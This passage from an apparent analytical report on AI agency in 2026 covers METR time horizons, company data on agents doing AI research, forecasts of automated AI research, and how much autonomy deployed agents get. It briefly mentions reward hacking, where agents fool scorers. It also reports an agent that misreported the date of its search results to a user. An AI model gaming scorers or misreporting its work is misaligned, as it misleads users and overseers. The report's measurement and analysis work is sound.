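### What AI companies find in their own research

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published data on how its coding agents do on the company's own research. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks the agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

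Success rates depend greatly on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between August and October, their success rate was 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

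METR's formula roughly converts these percentages into time horizons. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 170 and 340 minutes, the geometric midpoints of the ranges, the March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October figures imply about 133 and 16 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

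The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the curve was fitted to only two points and both 80% values lie well below the range of the tasks used to fit it. But they show how people can use the same data to argue that progress is fast or slow, depending on the success rate they choose.

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agency is growing slowly. He calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete with 80% success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published similar data when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. By his estimate, benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work and 41 times too long for Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's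 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest.

The factor of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about nine hours, but METR hasn't measured one that long at 80% success. The longest that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview. He estimates the higher number from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models that METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, and he assumes that this pattern continues. Comparing OpenAI's 16 minutes with the measured four hours would still give a large gap, a factor of 15, although that comparison involves an older model from a different company.

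### Why the measures diverge

Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's contractors start a task with no background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and spend part of their time learning their way around the project. Someone who already knows it may finish much sooner. Naam estimates the difference at up to tenfold, which could explain a good part of the gap but not all of it. The same task might count as two hours when METR's contractors are timed and 20 minutes when the researcher who would otherwise have done it is timed.

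The tasks also differ. Thomas Kwa and colleagues, who wrote METR's original paper on time horizons, gave their own account of its limits, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. They listed several systematic differences between their tasks and real work:

- Software has to be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with other autonomous agents.
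- Few tasks require an agent to be careful with a limited resource.
- Very few punish a single mistake.

Each of these probably makes the tests easier than real work. Launching a training run, for instance, uses expensive computing power, and one wrong setting can waste it. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents are so much worse at launching runs than at watching them, though the company's figures alone can't establish that.

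METR found in later work that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it automatically. A program can pass every test and still be too badly written for anyone to want to use it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's researchers complained of this problem, describing some of the output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

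Company data has a different problem. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that these changes may explain part of the rise in success rates. As researchers learn what agents do well, they will delegate more of it, and the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. They may also delegate harder problems as they come to trust the agents, which would hide improvement. OpenAI also measured its own products and estimated how long each task would have taken a person.

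Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and unrepresentative. This is a fair criticism of people who use the chart to predict when AI will automate all work. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. But the criticism is much weaker when applied to comparisons between models. Contrived tasks can still show that one agent does more than another if both attempt the same ones, and METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels.

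The same distinction applies to Naam's argument. If real work were always 30 times harder than METR's tasks, agents would be much less useful today than the chart suggests, but their horizon on real work would double just as fast. His stronger claim is that the factor is growing, but the evidence for this is thin so far. Google has published data for only one period, OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, and the slow growth he describes was measured over four months, at one company and for one success rate. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of several hours rose quickly over a slightly longer period. The data supports his view of how capable agents are in late 2026 better than his view of how fast they are improving.

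### Which characteristics a time horizon captures

A time horizon measures long-term planning more closely than it measures the other three characteristics of agency. Debugging a large system over many hours requires decisions that depend on earlier ones, and an agent that loses track of what it has tried will fail. The match isn't exact, because task length is measured by how long a person needs. If a person needs five hours of trial and error to write a program that an agent can write in one go, the agent can complete a long task without carrying out a long plan.

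The measure also depends on goal-directedness, since the agent has to keep working towards a scored objective without help. However, a low score might come from lack of skill or from failure to use it, and unlike Everitt and colleagues' ratio, METR's method can't separate the two. Reward hacking is a further complication, because an agent that fools the scorer may be pursuing a high score very persistently, but METR looks for such runs and corrects their scores.

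METR's tasks are only partly underspecified. They leave the method to the agent, but describe the goal precisely and set clear criteria for success. By contrast, a person who asks an agent to find out why sales fell hasn't said what a good answer would look like. METR's newer tasks, such as designing a useful evaluation, are closer to this kind of request, and models do worse on them.

OpenAI's account of where its research ideas come from suggests that this may be starting to change. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested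 a change. The researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This evidence is a handful of recollections from inside one company, but it concerns the choice of what to do, which time horizons don't measure.

A time horizon is a poor measure of directness of impact, which depends on an agent's permissions. METR runs agents in a test environment, and their successes there change nothing outside it. If two companies gave the same agent very different permissions, it would have different degrees of agency but the same time horizon.

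## Do the limits of present systems show that progress will be slow?

AI agents can finish far longer tasks than they could in 2023, but they still fail at work that a competent employee would get right. Some critics conclude from these failures that progress will be slow, and that more agentic systems therefore need little attention now. Chan and colleagues answered this objection to the development forecast in 2023, when AI systems were much less capable.

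### Why progress might be slow

AI researchers have often expected too much too soon. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. In a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early successes on simple problems had misled researchers about the hard ones.

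Dreyfus later wrote about the first-step fallacy, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term for assuming that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. An agent that can book a flight may be no closer to running a company, if that takes abilities the agent lacks altogether.

Recent forecasts have missed too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code by about September 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called this "very wrong", citing an estimate that AI generated about 40% of code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. (Claude had produced the estimate from industry surveys.)

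There are also technical reasons for doubt. Chan and colleagues cited tests by Valmeekam and colleagues in which large language models planned badly. They cited Bender and Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. If that is right, training on more text won't give a model an accurate understanding of the world.

Benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. METR (2025) found that on a small set of real software tasks, an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

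A critic can combine these points and argue that developers improve what they can easily measure, while the abilities that remain are hard in ways that current methods don't address. If so, the rapid gains so far would give little idea of how long the rest will take.

### Scaling and emergent agency

Chan and colleagues agreed that the technical problems were real and that researchers might not solve them. They defended only the claim that scaling up existing methods would make systems appreciably more agentic, without a large jump any time soon.

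They based this on scaling laws, which are equations that predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computing power used. A well-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 paper:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the equation L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is a language model's error when it predicts new text. N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, and A and B are constants. Their estimates were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the training text cuts the third by about 18%. The gains shrink with each doubling, but they are predictable. Chan and colleagues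 noted that researchers had found similar laws for reinforcement learning and had begun to look for them in robotics.

A scaling law for text predicts how well a model predicts text, but not directly how long a task an agent can finish. Chan and colleagues linked the two through emergent agency, meaning agency that nobody designed into the system. Models trained only to predict internet text had turned out to be able to do arithmetic and learn from a few examples, and many such abilities appeared only above a certain scale. In reinforcement learning, scaling up one approach had produced AdA, a system that adapted to unfamiliar problems in simulated 3D worlds about as quickly as people did.

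Language models can imitate the people whose writing they were trained on. A programmer used GPT-3 to write a conversation between himself and Albert Einstein, and researchers used language models to simulate the participants in psychology and economics studies. A model that can predict what a person with a goal would do next can also serve as part of a system that pursues the goal.

Emergence makes it more likely that agency will rise but harder to say when. If an ability appears abruptly at a certain scale, a smooth curve fitted to smaller models may not predict it.

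The 2023 claim has held up, since newer systems have appreciably more agency, but it is less clear that scaling alone was responsible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared several ways of fitting the trend in AI capabilities. On three of its four measures, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary language models and another for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then rose roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

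Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models used more computing power to answer each question. Chan and colleagues could fairly count these changes as part of the existing paradigm, because they had cited scaling laws for reinforcement learning. But a forecast based on model size alone would have missed a large part of the progress.

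### What happened to the limits named in 2023

Chan and colleagues noted that the language models of their time planned and reasoned poorly, and that they hallucinated, producing text with no basis in fact or in the user's request. They also noted that general-purpose systems such as Gato could only do tasks for which expert data was available, and fell short of human level on some of those.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested how far newer models had overcome the first two weaknesses. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts, with tools for searching customers, products, orders and support tickets. They did not limit the number of tool calls. A language model marked the results using detailed criteria that people had written.

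One task was to list the customers who had ordered a recalled motherboard in August 2025. The agent first had to look up the product's identification number and then search the orders for it. Two weaker models, Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium, skipped the lookup and searched for the product's name instead of its number. The strongest models had largely mastered this kind of planning, and METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that they can also carry out much longer plans. The 2023 finding that language models plan badly therefore no longer holds in its original form.

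Hallucination had become less of an obstacle but hadn't gone away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented an email address to look up a customer, then found the customer another way when the search failed. Kimi K2 Turbo's instructions gave the current date as September 2025, but it searched for orders from August 2024. It then reported the results as if they were from 2025, so the user would have had no sign of the error.

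The leading models struggled most with common sense. One task asked which support tickets should be reclassified as returns. GPT-5 found a message from a customer who wanted a refund because her son had used her card without permission. She hadn't noticed "until the package showed up a few hours ago". Since the package had arrived, this had to be a return, but GPT-5 left the ticket out. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of all tasks.

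These results cover one kind of work and date from December 2025, so the 40% figure describes models that were about a year old by late 2026. The order in which the difficulties appeared is probably more informative. Problems with common sense appeared after problems with planning partly because a model that fails at planning never gets far enough to show a lack of common sense, but this also means that models had begun to plan well enough for their other problems to show. Better common sense might not answer Bender and Koller, because their argument concerns what a model can understand in principle.

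The way AI systems depend on expert data has changed. With reinforcement learning, a model can improve by trial and error, without an expert's demonstration to copy, but people still have to supply the tasks and a way of marking them. At the simulated shop, people with customer-support experience designed the tasks. This work is much cheaper in programming than in fields where only an expert can recognise a good answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the apparent agency of AI systems depends heavily on human labour, and that is still true.

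### When a limit is evidence about speed

A failure rate measured once shows the present level. If a model fails 40% of tasks one year, its successor might fail 35% or 5% the next, and we can't predict which from the first measurement alone.

METR's trials with software developers show how quickly a limit can disappear. The AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers. By early 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that newer tools probably sped them up, although it no longer considered its trial method reliable. Amodei's forecast about code was wrong for the software industry in 2025, but The Decoder later reported Anthropic's statement that Claude was writing most of the company's code.

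A limit is stronger evidence that progress will be slow when several generations of models have barely improved on it, or when we know why it exists and have reason to think that current methods won't remove it. Weak results on tasks that need judgement are better evidence of slow progress than hallucination is, because it's hard to reward a model for good judgement.

Even a lasting limit may not slow progress much. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods could give a model good research taste, the ability to choose which ideas are worth pursuing. It points out that most progress between major breakthroughs is incremental and that Claude already does this kind of work well. If so, people could choose which ideas to pursue while AI does a growing share of the remaining work.

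Progress can also slow because its inputs stop growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing power, and that growth has to slow once the share is large. It also projects that continued growth in computing power after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

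This is a better reason to expect slow progress than a list of things AI can't do, because it explains why growth was fast and why it might end. But a slowdown wouldn't undo earlier gains. After two years, time horizons that double every three and a half months are about ten times as long as they would be if they doubled every seven months.

Dreyfus's argument works best against forecasts with a distant endpoint, such as AI that can do any job. The development forecast only compares new systems with earlier ones, so it can be correct even if AI never reaches such an endpoint.

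### From a week of work to a month

How soon AI models progress from a week of work to a month of work depends heavily on the growth rate. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful models can complete tasks that would take a person 30 to 40 hours. Forty hours is a normal working week, and Megan Kinniment of METR counts a month as 167 working hours, according to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, a Taiwanese news report.

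If the time horizon doubles every d months, the wait in months is

T = d × log₂(167 / 40)

The logarithm is about 2.1, so the horizon has to double about twice. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months. In METR's original paper on time horizons, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

If the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark tasks and real work at OpenAI stays constant, agents need about five more doublings to handle a month of real work:

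| Step | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 167 hours on benchmark tasks | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Closing a 33-fold gap | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Total | 7.1 | 26 months | 50 months |

Even a fixed 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work delays the result by only one and a half to three years. A widening gap would matter more, because it would lengthen every doubling on real work. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and the gap doubled every six months, horizons on real work would double only every nine months (1/3.6 − 1/6 = 1/9), and 7.1 doublings would take more than five years. If the gap doubled as fast as the benchmark horizon, the horizon on real work would not grow.

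The starting point is uncertain too. Todd's estimate comes from an index of benchmark scores, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Naam calculated the factor of 33 for one company at an 80% success rate, so the table only illustrates how the quantities combine.

Forecasts of when AI will manage a week's work can depend on whether a week means clock hours or working hours. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and a seven-month doubling time, and expects AI models to manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. These dates fit a week of 168 clock hours, which is about a month of working hours. With a 40-hour week, the forecast for a week's work would be early 2027.

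### Does AI speed up AI research?

The doubling time would fall if AI systems helped to build their successors faster. METR staff investigated this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

They had unusual access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

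METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark results, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a lower estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Someone with access only to public models would therefore see less acceleration.

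METR is confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that this may soon change.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own speedup. Those using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considers this very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do, because some work still has to wait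 for experiments or other people.

In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

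Others doubt that AI explains most of the speedup. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, in Naam's summary, and they leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic started behind its competitors, and catching up is easier than leading. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may overstate real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. But it says its estimate could also be too low, for example because AI may soon automate more of the research.

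METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this dispute, because Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, data and computing power for experiments, all of which can speed up research without help from AI. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a UK House of Commons committee, White (2026) broadly accepts METR's conclusions on Anthropic's behalf but refuses to hand over the full report. The committee's chair replied the same day under the same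 title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). That request seems reasonable, since a confidential copy would reveal nothing to competitors.

There is some reason to want such a check. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. METR calculated from the document's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

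The assessment is good evidence that progress on checkable tasks has sped up at one leading company, and weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. It also counts against the expectation that growth would slow in 2026. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times and that it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

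### What forecasters expect

The development forecast doesn't depend on when any particular kind of AI arrives, but people deciding how soon to prepare often want a date. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in November 2026 after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz summarises the updated forecasts, which are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much.

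The forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that could take over AI research from people, will probably arrive in 2027. They see a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. A system could take over AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at their work, so the first forecast could come true without the second. Mowshowitz expects the second system to follow quickly, because developers could use the first to build it.

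The AI Futures forecasters call METR's assessment the biggest single influence on their new dates. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A forecast that changes by three years after one heavily redacted report could easily change again. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

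The AI Futures forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. For the first months it covered, their scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. It projected that AI systems would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by a date in the summer of 2025, but the best score at that point was about 75%, as the forum user tdko noted at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's lead writers, later underestimated progress, giving only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that occurred in 2026.

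## How much agency do the systems in use have?

AI companies have quickly built more agentic systems, but this doesn't show how much agency people allow them. It is easy to confuse how many organisations use agents, how much agency those agents have, and how much of it their users allow. For example, a coding agent might be able to work alone for an hour however many companies use it, and each user can still make it ask before every change.

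### What became of the 2023 examples

Chan and colleagues supported their deployment forecast by citing systems that were in use, or close to it, in early 2023. The industrial systems among them have lasted. Google's first AI system for cooling data centres, from 2016, recommended settings that people then applied. In 2018, Google let a later version control the cooling directly, within safety limits and with operators able to take over. Phaidra, which former DeepMind engineers helped to found, sells similar control systems to other data-centre operators.

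Recommender systems also kept using reinforcement learning. In December 2023, Meta released Pearl, a set of reinforcement-learning tools, and described uses for it in its own recommendation and advertising systems. The large platforms publish little about how far ahead their live recommenders plan, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those systems have gained agency since.

The examples that handled ordinary computer tasks did worse as products. OpenAI retired ChatGPT plug-ins in spring 2024, about a year after introducing them. AutoGPT's developers turned it into a platform on which users assemble agents from ready-made steps. Adept never made ACT-1 generally available. In June 2024, Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired some of its staff, including its chief executive, David Luan. Luan then led the Amazon laboratory that released Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser,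 in March 2025.

Other products took over the same tasks. Chan and colleagues mentioned finding and buying an item online as one task for ACT-1. Staufer and colleagues found that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could operate websites for its users but needed their approval at checkout. More general connections replaced plug-ins, and many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools.

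The deployment forecast did well when judged by the tasks, which are a better guide than the named products. Someone who tracked only the products might have concluded in 2024 that the forecast was failing.

### How many organisations use agents

The official US figures cover AI of any kind, so the share of businesses that use agents can be no higher than these figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports on a nationally representative survey that the bureau runs every two weeks. The working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses an extra set of questions from the same survey and also gives a figure that weights each business by its number of employees.

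The best-known figures on agents come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), for which the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | 17% to 20% |
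| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US businesses that use AI, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | nearly 90% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at large organisations that are scaling agents | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at smaller organisations that are scaling agents | 22% |

The gap between 20% and 90% comes largely from differences in who responded. Most American businesses are small, whereas 595 of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Large companies use AI far more than small ones. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share using AI is 50% to 60%, according to the working paper.

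In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at about 22%. Because one function is enough, a company can be counted even if most of its staff have never worked with an agent. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function, and the highest figures were for IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

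According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms used AI in the middle of 2025, as they had predicted six months earlier. The share appears to have doubled by December, but some of the increase may come from a change in the survey question. In November, the Census Bureau switched from asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" to asking about AI used in any business function.

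Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's description of a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Census Bureau's latest expectation, 20% to 23%, therefore suggests that the number of users will grow steadily, without a sudden jump.

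### How much agency the agents have

Staufer and colleagues give the most detailed picture of high-agency products. They screened 95 candidates and documented 30 in their index as of 31 December 2025. Because they chose products for their high agency, the index can't show how common such systems are. They relied on public documents and correspondence with the developers, and did not test how the agents behave.

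They graded autonomy with Feng and colleagues' five levels, which run from a user who directs everything (level 1) to one who only observes (level 5). The results depend on the type of product:

- Chat assistants, such as Claude and Gemini, mostly work at levels 1 to 3. They carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message.
- Browser agents work at levels 4 and 5. Once Perplexity's Comet has its instructions, the user can't easily steer it until it finishes.
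- Business platforms have low autonomy while a person designs the agent, often with AI help, and levels 3 to 5 afterwards. An incoming email or a change in a database can then start the agent with nobody watching.

The same product can also operate at several levels. ChatGPT is at level 1 in an ordinary conversation and at level 3 or higher when it does a long research task, so a user may not realise how much it will do in response to a particular request.

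Safety documentation has not kept up. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own safety report, rather than one about the underlying model. This gap matters because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers can't tell which.

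The tools built for agents give a broader view of one characteristic, directness of impact. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers had created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools come in packages called MCP servers. Stein used a language model to sort them into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 classifications and agreed with 81% of them.

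Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. They are only 36% of published tools, so developers download them disproportionately often. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, where its possible actions are hardest to list in advance.

The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but such tools are still a small part of the total. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of server downloads, and most action tools support tasks with moderate stakes.

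This is good evidence that agents are gaining more direct ways to affect the world, but it doesn't show how often agents use them. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures. A download shows that someone installed a package, perhaps only to try it, and Stein had to count each installation as one use of every tool in the package. A few popular packages with many action tools could therefore shift the percentages considerably.

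The number of users also grew much faster than the share of action tools. Server downloads rose 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from about 80,000 to 14 million, while the share of action tools grew 2.4-fold over a slightly longer period. Most of the increase in agents' total effect on the world therefore probably came from wider use rather than from the change in what a typical tool can do.

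Agents that companies build for their own purposes seem to have much less agency. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 86 systems they focused on, all in real use or in a pilot, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

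Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the order of the main steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step but doesn't choose the steps. In terms of the 2023 characteristics, it has some underspecification within each step and very little long-term planning.

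The 68% figure is less solid than the size of the survey suggests, because only 60 people answered that question about a deployed system. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random, since the researchers recruited through conferences, online courses and their own professional networks. The data also predate the models of 2026. Still, the interviews are consistent with the survey, and research prototypes in the full survey ran for substantially more steps than the systems in use.

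### How much agency users allow

A limit of ten steps may reflect the company's choices more than the model's abilities. We need records of use to find out how much freedom people give an agent that could act with more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action.

Most people use the agent in short bursts. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, where a turn is the period in which the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled, which Anthropic thinks may have changed the mix of people and projects.

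Users also let Claude Code do more without asking as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to supervise the work as it happens instead of approving actions in advance. This pattern may not hold in fields such as law or medicine, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

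Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Instructions from users who knew their subject well led to about 12 actions, and those from novices to about five. So the agent's freedom grows with the user's ability to say what they want, at least in this kind of work. The study left out sessions that run without a person, where agents probably have the most freedom.

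Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls made by agents that other companies build on its models. It estimated that 73% of the calls had a human involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest goals to 67% for the most complex. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with a human involved are probably lower.

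Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its best argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped with each new model if better models were the only cause. Anthropic's staff also intervened less often, down from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

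Ritchie and colleagues argue instead that the ten-step limit in Pan and colleagues' survey reflects real limits in what agents can do, given how often even the best model failed at their simulated shop. But they didn't test whether agents do worse when the limit is higher, and Pan and colleagues say teams chose the limit deliberately, giving up some capability to get reliable results.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider how reliable an agent has to be, because time horizons shrink sharply as the required success rate rises. A programmer who can run tests and discard a bad result may have a lot of autonomy left to give an agent, but an insurance company that learns of a mistake months later may have none. Anthropic's data come mostly from programmers, and Anthropic profits when people delegate more, so this overhang of unused autonomy is probably smaller in the rest of the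 economy than its figures suggest.

### Profit

Chan and colleagues expected four social and political pressures to keep agency rising: profit, military rivalry, scientific curiosity and prestige, and the lack of regulation. They argued that more agentic systems would be more profitable because they need less human labour and can find better solutions when nobody has prescribed the method. Their example of such a solution was AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but helped it win.

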